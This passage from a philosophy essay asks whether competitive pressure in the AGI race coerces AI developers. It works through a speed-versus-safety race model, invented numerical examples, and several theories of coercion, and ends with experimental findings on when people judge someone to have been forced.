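B might say that leaving the frontier would be pointless, because a catastrophe caused by A would ruin B anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses this reasoning with a mathematical model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model's starting assumptions are that firms see enormous value in being first to build artificial general intelligence, and that unsafe development might cause a catastrophe that harms everyone.

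In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms makes each firm spend a larger share on speed. The technology then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each one's expected losses exceed its expected gains from success.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose being first is worth 10 to a firm if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm 30, whoever causes it. If A races alone, the chance of a catastrophe is 50%, so B expects to lose 15 by staying out. If B joins, both firms hurry and the chance rises to 55%, but B now has an even chance of being first. Its expected result is

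0.5 × 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 30 = −14.25.

B does slightly better by racing, but even a firm certain of coming first would expect to lose 12. Everyone else faces an extra five percentage points of risk.

In the example, B is exposed to the risk that A destroys everything whether or not B races. B's managers therefore cannot cite that risk as a reason they have to race, because racing would not avoid it. By staying out, B loses only 0.75, the difference between −14.25 and −15. It would be hard to argue that this loss entitles B to make a catastrophe more likely for everyone else. B could count part of A's risk as a loss from staying out only if B's run made A's less dangerous.

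B also has a reason to leave in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where concentrating the same resources in fewer firms makes the race safer. B's departure could therefore help even if its chips and engineers went to its competitors. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago News, more resources can make a race between a few firms safer, because each firm has more to spend on both safety and speed. B could still object that the remaining firms are more careless than it is.

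A firm can make the race safer without leaving it. If it can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and every firm may be better off. The pauses of 2026 are a poor test of this, because both companies presented them as a way to fix particular problems and resumed most of the work within weeks. Competitors had no reason to expect either company to stay slow. Anthropic's old promise to pause might have been closer to such a commitment, but the company was able to revise it and did so in February.

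We can't learn from the model how much OpenAI or Google values being first, how quickly extra safety work reduces the danger, or whether there are already so many developers that all of them should expect to lose by racing. The model also assumes that being first is enormously valuable, which Arbel and Tokson doubt because competitors learn each other's methods within months. If they are right, B loses less by coming second, so it is more reasonable to expect B to slow down.

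## How non-moralized theories classify the same conduct

Under a moralized theory, a developer whose competitor has done nothing wrong is not coerced, however much pressure it faces. The developer might reply that the theory is mistaken, because whether someone is forced should depend on power and options, not on who has which rights. Cohen's objection about the justly imprisoned man relies on the same idea. If a non-moralized definition of coercion covered lawful scaling, developers could at least truthfully say that their rivals coerce them.

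Some theories explain coercion by how the recipient's situation changes, and others by what the coercer does and has the power to do. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, draws this distinction and finds that nearly all recent non-moralized theories focus on the recipient. They usually compare her situation with a baseline defined without reference to rights.

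### One announcement, several baselines

An example with invented numbers shows how much the classification depends on the baseline. Suppose firm B is worth 100 if firm A does not scale, and 40 if A scales and B stays cautious. A announces that it will start its less guarded run unless B licenses its dataset to A. Licensing would cost B 40, because A could use the data to compete with it, so B is worth 60 if it signs and A calls off the run. In every version that follows, B does better by signing than by refusing.

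If everyone already expected A's run, B would have ended up at 40 without the announcement, and refusing leaves it at 40, so A has made an offer on the predictive baseline. If the run is a surprise that A devised to get the dataset, B would otherwise have ended up at 100. Refusing then leaves B 60 worse off, so the same announcement is a threat.

Outsiders will often be unsure what A would have done. If *p* is the chance that A would have started the run anyway, B's expected worth without the announcement is 100 − 60*p*, and refusing leaves B worse off by 60(1 − *p*). If *p* is one-half, the baseline is 70 and B loses 30 by refusing. So any doubt that A would have started the run anyway makes the announcement a threat, though perhaps a slight one. When *p* exceeds two-thirds, the baseline drops below 60 and B gains by signing, which makes A's proposal a throffer.

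David Zimmerman proposed a different baseline in 1981. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, a destitute person on an island accepts work for a pittance that barely keeps her alive. The job is better than no work, but she is stuck on the island only because the employer prevents anyone from building boats. Zimmerman compares the job with what she could have had without the employer's interference. If she would rather have built a boat and left, the job offer is coercive. Another employer who offered the same pittance but had nothing to do with the boats would not be coercing her.

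A might have hindered B in a similar way by signing exclusive contracts with the chip suppliers B relies on. Suppose that without those contracts B could have trained its own well-guarded model and been worth 70 even though A scaled. B would prefer that to the 60 it gets by accepting A's deal, so on Zimmerman's test A's proposal is coercive even if everyone expected the run. If B would have been worth only 55 with the chips, it would prefer A's deal, and the test would not count the proposal as coercive.

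It is hard to decide what counts as hindrance. Every chip A buys is one that B can't buy, so if ordinary purchases counted, A would hinder B merely by trading. If only unfair purchases counted, the theory would again depend on the moral judgment that Zimmerman wanted to avoid. He could instead count purchases that A made in order to keep chips from B, so that hindrance would depend on A's purpose. Even then, A seems to coerce B through the contracts, and its later proposal only takes advantage of them, as the encyclopedia suggests of the island. B's real complaint would be about the contracts, and B would have it even if A had never asked for the dataset.

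The moral baseline gives a different result when the run is a surprise. B has no right to customers who prefer a better model, so if A's run would take only those customers, B is entitled to no more than 40 and A has made no threat. If 10 of the 60 B would lose would come from customers A could win only by leaving outsiders to bear the run's risks, B can claim to be entitled to 50, and A has made a threat.

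Michael Gorr sets the baseline by what the recipient prefers. On his view, A makes a threat in every version, since B would always prefer that A neither scale nor ask for anything. But B might like it even better if A left the market, and suppose that would make B worth 130. A would then count as threatening B if it said it would keep selling its present model unless B bought it out, even though refusing would leave B exactly where it is. Gorr's baseline therefore counts a great many ordinary business proposals as threats.

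| Version of the announcement | Baseline for B | B's worth if it refuses | B's worth if it signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's run already expected | 40 | 40 | 60 | Offer |
| A's run a surprise | 100 | 40 | 60 | Threat |
| A's exclusive chip contracts removed | 70 | 40 | 60 | Coercive offer |
| B's entitlement alone | 40 | 40 | 60 | Offer |
| B's preference | 100 or more | 40 | 60 | Threat |

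The versions also differ in how far B should believe A. Anderson (2010) points out in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* that carrying out a threat is often a burden to the threatener and gains him little once the other party has refused. If he would gain from carrying it out, he has a reason to do so even if the other party complies. If A's run is profitable, B should have expected it, and needs a contract that stops A from starting it after B has signed. If it is unprofitable, A has little reason to start it once B says no. The run A devised purely to frighten B is therefore both the clearest threat on the predictive baseline and the one B has most reason to doubt.

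States and mafias are exceptions because they make threats regularly and may carry one out at a loss to protect their reputations. A developer that demands data from dozens of firms might do the same.

### How hard a proposal presses

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, was mainly interested in when consent is voluntary enough to count. In *Harm to Self* (1986) he discusses a millionaire who offers to pay for a gravely ill child's surgery if the child's mother becomes his mistress. The offer gives her a way to pay that she didn't have before. Feinberg still thinks it coerces her, because the millionaire uses her desperation to make her do something she would otherwise refuse.

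On this approach, whether B expected the run matters less than how bad 40 would be. In every version B is choosing between 60 and 40, so the gap that makes it sign is the same. If B could carry on with fewer customers, it is under pressure but can probably say no. If its debts come to 50, a fall to 40 would make it insolvent, and its situation is more like the mother's.

But pressure alone can't distinguish A's announcement from plain scaling. Suppose A scales without demanding anything, and B would be worth 40 if it stayed cautious but 60 if it trained a larger model too. B faces the same numbers as before and feels the same pressure. A theory that measured only pressure would have to count plain scaling as coercive, along with a drought that leaves a farmer choosing between the same two sums. Feinberg avoids this by requiring that somebody use the pressure to make the other person do something.

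Anderson objects in his 2008 article that many theories treat the coercer as a kind of natural disaster, which sets the terms of the victim's choice and then disappears. A real coercer picks his victim, looks for her weak points and can demand more when she gives in. If B licenses one dataset, A may come back for another, whereas a farmer who sells her herd during a drought doesn't make the next drought more likely.

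### What the coercer does

In articles from 1996 and 2000, Grant Lamond argues that whether a proposal is coercive depends on the proposer's reasons. Roughly, a proposal is coercive if the proposer says he will bring something about because it would be unwelcome to the recipient. A robber threatens to injure a passer-by only because people will pay to avoid injury. A shopkeeper's refusal to hand over a coat without payment may also be unwelcome to the customer, but she refuses because she wants money for the coat, and she would do so even if he never felt the cold.

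Lamond's test often gives the same result as the predictive baseline, because a run devised to frighten B is usually both a surprise and a deliberate disadvantage. The results differ when A unexpectedly finds cheap chips and plans a run that will make money. The run is a surprise, so A's proposal to drop it in return for the dataset is a threat on the predictive baseline. But A wants the run for the profit, and B's loss is a side effect. A is offering to give up something valuable in exchange for the dataset, which on Lamond's account is closer to selling a coat than to making a threat. If A also leaves out safeguards just to alarm B, that part of the plan is a deliberate disadvantage.

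In the plain scaling case, A takes B's customers because it wants customers. The banker accused of opening a barber shop to ruin Edward Tuttle comes closer to Lamond's coercer, since he supposedly wanted the loss because it would hurt Tuttle. But he would be a coercer on Lamond's account only if he were using the loss to control what Tuttle did, not simply enjoying it.

Anderson argues that most writers before Nozick connected coercion with force, and his own theory takes up that idea. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, wrote in 1966 about decisions that someone can carry out however "bloody minded" the other person is. Anderson's *enforcement approach* identifies coercion with the power to stop someone from doing most of what she might want to do, most plainly by killing, injuring or imprisoning her. A person coerces others if she creates or uses such power to constrain them,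 whether directly or through threats. She can do this even if no one changes their behaviour, so a law against murder coerces people who never wanted to kill anyone.

Anderson thinks an economic threat is coercive when one firm, or a few acting together, can cut someone off from something she needs for nearly everything else, such as food, housing, banking or work. He calls such situations relatively rare because there are usually other suppliers. B could still hire, train and sell if A trained a larger model, so A's threat to train one would not normally be coercive. It would be different if A owned the only data centres B could use and threatened to shut B out of them. A developer that rents its computers from a competitor therefore has more reason to worry about losing access to them than about the competitor's next model.

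Anderson also distinguishes between having power over someone and having made her weak. If a person falls into a hole through her own carelessness, the only passer-by has power over her, and he may behave badly by asking a high price for a rope. He does something more serious if he dug the hole and pushed her in. Similarly, a competitor who takes advantage of debts B ran up itself exploits B's weakness but did not create it.

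Anderson makes a further distinction that matters if B signs to protect the public from A's less guarded run. A kidnapper has power over the hostage but makes his demand to someone else. Anderson would say that the kidnapper coerces a parent who pays, because she has an obligation to protect her child, but not someone who pays only out of fondness for the hostage. His example is a website whose owners threatened to cook a rabbit called Toby unless people sent them $50,000. Nobody had an obligation to save Toby, so on his view nobody who sent money was coerced. B is more like the parent if it has a duty to protect the public from A's run, and more like the people who paid for the rabbit if it merely cares what happens. For B to be coerced, A would also need real power over the public, and it is doubtful that a small chance of an accident gives A that power.

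States have the kind of power Anderson means more often than companies do. Building up that power is not coercion until a state uses it, or threatens to use it, to constrain others. Anderson discusses William Edmundson's example of a bullied boy who builds up his muscles until the bully loses interest, and replies that making oneself hard to attack differs from preparing to disable an attacker. A state that uses AI to secure its own power grid is like the boy. A state that lets a rival know it will black out the rival's cities if the rival crosses some line is coercing the rival, even if the rival had no plans to cross that line.

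Threatened sabotage is also simpler to classify under Anderson's theory than under the moralized theories. A state that threatens to wreck a rival's AI project coerces the rival, whether or not the project is a wrongful bid for dominance. One can then discuss whether the coercion is justified without denying that it took place.

### Being subject to someone else's will

Garnett thinks that moralized and non-moralized theorists are describing different things. When people want to know whether someone did wrong, or whether a contract binds, they need a moralized concept. But people also say that coercion makes a life go worse, even when nobody has broken any rule. Here they mean that one person is living by another's purposes. A person may be in this condition because someone physically compels her or manipulates her wishes, but Garnett analyses in detail only the case in which someone arranges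 her options. Put in terms of A and B, his conditions are that:

1. B does something because she believes it is her only way to avoid an outcome below some threshold of badness.
2. A has successfully acted to get her to do it, either by helping to make that belief true or by helping to give it to her.
3. A has some reason for getting her to do it that is not what moves her.

In one of Garnett's cases, a very poor man who has no other way to get money sells a kidney for $1,000. The buyer did not make him poor and owes him nothing, but the seller still serves the buyer's purposes because he has no acceptable alternative. Garnett says that offering a million dollars might make the deal fair, but the seller would be just as subject to the buyer's will. By contrast, a corrupt customs official threatens to seize one of a rich traveller's many neckties unless he pays a $100 bribe. The official wrongs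 him, but the traveller could easily give up the tie, so he keeps his independence.

Whether A subjects B to its will in the conditional announcement case depends mostly on the threshold. A and B have different reasons, since A wants the data and B wants to survive, and A has clearly acted to get the licence. If B is well funded and could live with being worth 40, it resembles the traveller, but if it would collapse, it resembles the man who sells his kidney, whether or not everybody had expected A's run. If a third firm offered B an acceptable way to stay in business, B would no longer have to do what A wants.

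This theory is awkward to apply to a company, which has no life that can go well or badly. Its founders do, and perhaps they lose something when a competitor can dictate their plans. The theory fits states better, since a people that must obey a foreign government loses much the same thing as a person who must obey a master. In either case, a finding of coercion under this theory does not excuse B. Garnett says questions of blame and consent call for the moralized concept, so a developer can't use his account of what is bad about coercion to blame its rival.

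In the plain scaling case, B may truthfully say that training a larger model is its only way to avoid ruin. The case still fails the second condition, because A did not act to make B scale. Garnett also describes a broader way of being subject to another person's will, which does not require that person to intend it. His example is a woman who always gives way to her violent husband, who is too self-absorbed to notice his effect on her. Garnett thinks this makes her unfree, but he does not call it coercion. B might see its position as similar, except that the woman does what her husband wants, while A would rather B did not scale.

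B could compare A to Nozick's imagined researchers, who threaten people with guns to see how they react and do not care whether their victims pay or get shot. Surely they coerce the people who pay, so perhaps A can coerce B without caring what B does. Garnett answers that the researchers do want each victim to do one of two things, and they block every other way out. A doesn't want B to scale or to decline, and would be happy if B found some third thing to do.

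### What both kinds of theory require

The results for the three cases are as follows. The state programme here is one whose government has made no demand.

| Account | What makes a proposal coercive | Plain scaling | Conditional announcement | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive baseline | Refusing leaves the recipient worse off than she would have been | No proposal | Threat if the run was unexpected | No proposal |
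| Zimmerman | The proposer has kept her from something she would prefer to the deal | No proposal | Coercive if A's chip contracts did this | No proposal |
| Gorr | Refusing leaves her worse off than she would like | No proposal | Threat | No proposal |
| Feinberg | It uses severe pressure to make her act | Pressure, but no proposal | Coercive if B can't bear the loss | Pressure, but no proposal |
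| Lamond | It promises a disadvantage because it is one | B's loss is a side effect | Coercive if A planned the run to hurt B | Not without an aim to control |
| Anderson | It draws on power to stop her from acting | No such power used | Only if A controls something essential | Only if the state uses its power to constrain the rival |
| Garnett | It makes her serve another's purposes to avoid something terrible | A does not seek B's response | Coercive if B would fall below the threshold | Rival's response not sought |

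Non-moralized theories disagree a good deal about the conditional announcement. Although they don't require A to have done anything wrong, none of them classifies plain scaling as coercion. Moralized and non-moralized theorists both accept some version of Kiener's idea that coercion is a way of controlling what someone does. Wrongfulness matters only once there is an attempt to control someone. The same reasoning applies to a state programme without a demand, except that a state can also coerce by force alone.

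A developer therefore gains little by switching to a non-moralized theory. To claim that it is coerced, it would also have to drop the requirement of control, as some social theorists do. Anderson's example is the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, which treats coercion as a fact about how a society is arranged, not as something one agent does to another. In that sense, one could say that the race coerces every developer in it. But this would not identify a coercer, and each developer would be as much a part of the arrangement as its rivals.

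Moralized and non-moralized theories are more likely to disagree about conditions on trade between states. On the moral baseline, the hypothetical American proposal to sell China its best chips in return for inspections is an offer. But the United States has also pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Zimmerman's test compares the American proposal with what China could have bought or built without that pressure. If China would prefer that alternative, the offer is coercive, even if the United States was entitled to apply the pressure and had good reasons to. China would then have been coerced into accepting inspections, which would tend to slow an AI race.

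### Whether ordinary commerce is coercive

Critics often say that if we define coercion without moral judgments, we will find it everywhere in business. In Anderson's example, a bookseller has a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*, and a customer feels his life is incomplete without it. The seller demands a very high price and "threatens" to keep the book if he doesn't pay. Almost nobody thinks this is coercion, but the seller's proposal has the same form as a robber's.

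Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, would have accepted the comparison. He argued in 1923 that an employer can tell a worker to accept his terms or go hungry only because the law stops her from taking food that belongs to someone else. In the same way, the state enforces every owner's refusal to sell. Hale thought that workers also coerce employers by threatening to withhold their labour, and that calling something coercive does not condemn it.

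Matt Zwolinski's *Are Markets Coercive?*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarian post introducing his 2026 article of the same name in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, raises a counterexample to the view that keeping property from people coerces them. The law also stops a dying patient from taking a stranger's kidney, so on this view the stranger seems to coerce the patient by keeping it. Zwolinski thinks libertarians make the opposite mistake when they say that voluntary exchange is by definition not coercive, which moralizes coercion and leaves the word with no evaluative force of its own.

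The kidney example counts against Hale's focus on the law more than against the theories in the table. A man who keeps his kidney has proposed nothing to the patient and is not trying to control her. If he offered it in exchange for her house, this would still be an offer under the predictive baseline, because she would otherwise die. Feinberg and Garnett might call it coercive, and that doesn't seem absurd, because she would be giving up her home on a stranger's terms to stay alive.

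Defenders of non-moralized theories can also say, with Hale, that identifying an act as coercion doesn't condemn it. Anderson's 2008 article supports this with the case of an armed police officer, who uses the same technique as a robber but for a good purpose. If only wrongful threats coerced, it would be hard to explain why a state may stop private groups from threatening people for equally good purposes. For example, activists might threaten to cut the power to A's data centre because they believe its next training run could kill millions. Even people who share that fear may not want private groups to enforce their own judgment in this way. They need a word for the activists' conduct that doesn't depend on whether the activists are right about A.

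This is a good reply to the charge for force, but it is much less convincing for prices. Governments have a reason to keep track of everyone who uses guns and power cuts to enforce decisions, but no similar reason to keep track of everyone who refuses to sell below a certain price. If a definition covers all of these sellers, as Gorr's does, we learn very little about any one of them by applying it. Anderson's definition is narrow enough to avoid the problem, because most sellers face competitors and control nothing essential. Garnett's threshold excludes the bookseller too, at least if her customer can live without the book.

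The reply also makes a finding of coercion less useful to the person coerced. In 2012 Zwolinski wrote that workplaces were "rife with coercion", so he doubted that the concept could separate permissible conduct from the rest. A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012) answered that coercion is still an apt concept for understanding freedom, even though other things also hinder freedom. Both could be right, because someone might fairly say that a job offer leaves a worker unfree and still have no complaint against the employer. Garnett largely takes this view of wage labour and adds that competition between employers tends to make it less coercive. Competition between developers might likewise reduce the coercion of people who depend on AI models, even while it puts more pressure on the developers.

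### Who people say was forced

Theorists on both sides appeal to what people would ordinarily call force or coercion. Psychologists and philosophers have tested some of these ordinary judgments, and their results suggest that the judgments are partly moral.

In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom* (2009), Jonathan Phillips and Joshua Knobe adapted a case from Aristotle in which a ship caught in a storm will sink unless the captain makes it lighter. Some participants read that he threw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and others that he threw his wife overboard. Although each act was described as the only way to save the ship, participants were more willing to agree that the captain was forced to act when he threw the cargo. The storm was the same in both versions, but they differed in how bad the captain's act was.

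*The Paradox of Moral Focus* (2011), by Liane Young and Phillips, replaced natural danger with a person who makes somebody else act. When the act was immoral, participants tended to agree that the first person forced the second to do it, but not that the second was forced by the first, although the two statements mean the same thing. Young and Phillips suggest that participants were judging whichever person the sentence focused on, and wanted to hold both responsible. The pattern appeared only when the people in the story acted intentionally.

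In a 2015 article, Phillips, Jamie Luguri and Knobe reused earlier stories and again found that moral judgments affected who seemed free. They found that this is probably because people think more about what a person could have done instead when the act is wrong, which makes the act seem less forced.

If people judge developers in the same way, those who think building a larger model is reckless will tend to say that the firm had a choice, and those who think it prudent will more easily accept that competitors forced the firm to build it. The two groups could disagree about this even if they agreed on every fact about the competition. People might also accept "China is forcing America to race" more readily than "America is forced to race by China", especially if they disapprove of racing.

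None of this shows that Wertheimer was right about threats, because the experiments varied what the chooser did, while his proposal prong concerns what the threatener proposes to do. The 2009 story had a storm and no threatener, and in the 2011 stories the first person looked worse mainly because of what he made the second one do. A test of the proposal prong would keep B's act and losses fixed and vary only whether A had a right to do what it threatened. Garnett's two pharmacists, who withhold the same medicine for the same $50, would suit this test. Even a clear result would show only how people use the word "forced", which they may use partly to express blame they had already decided on.
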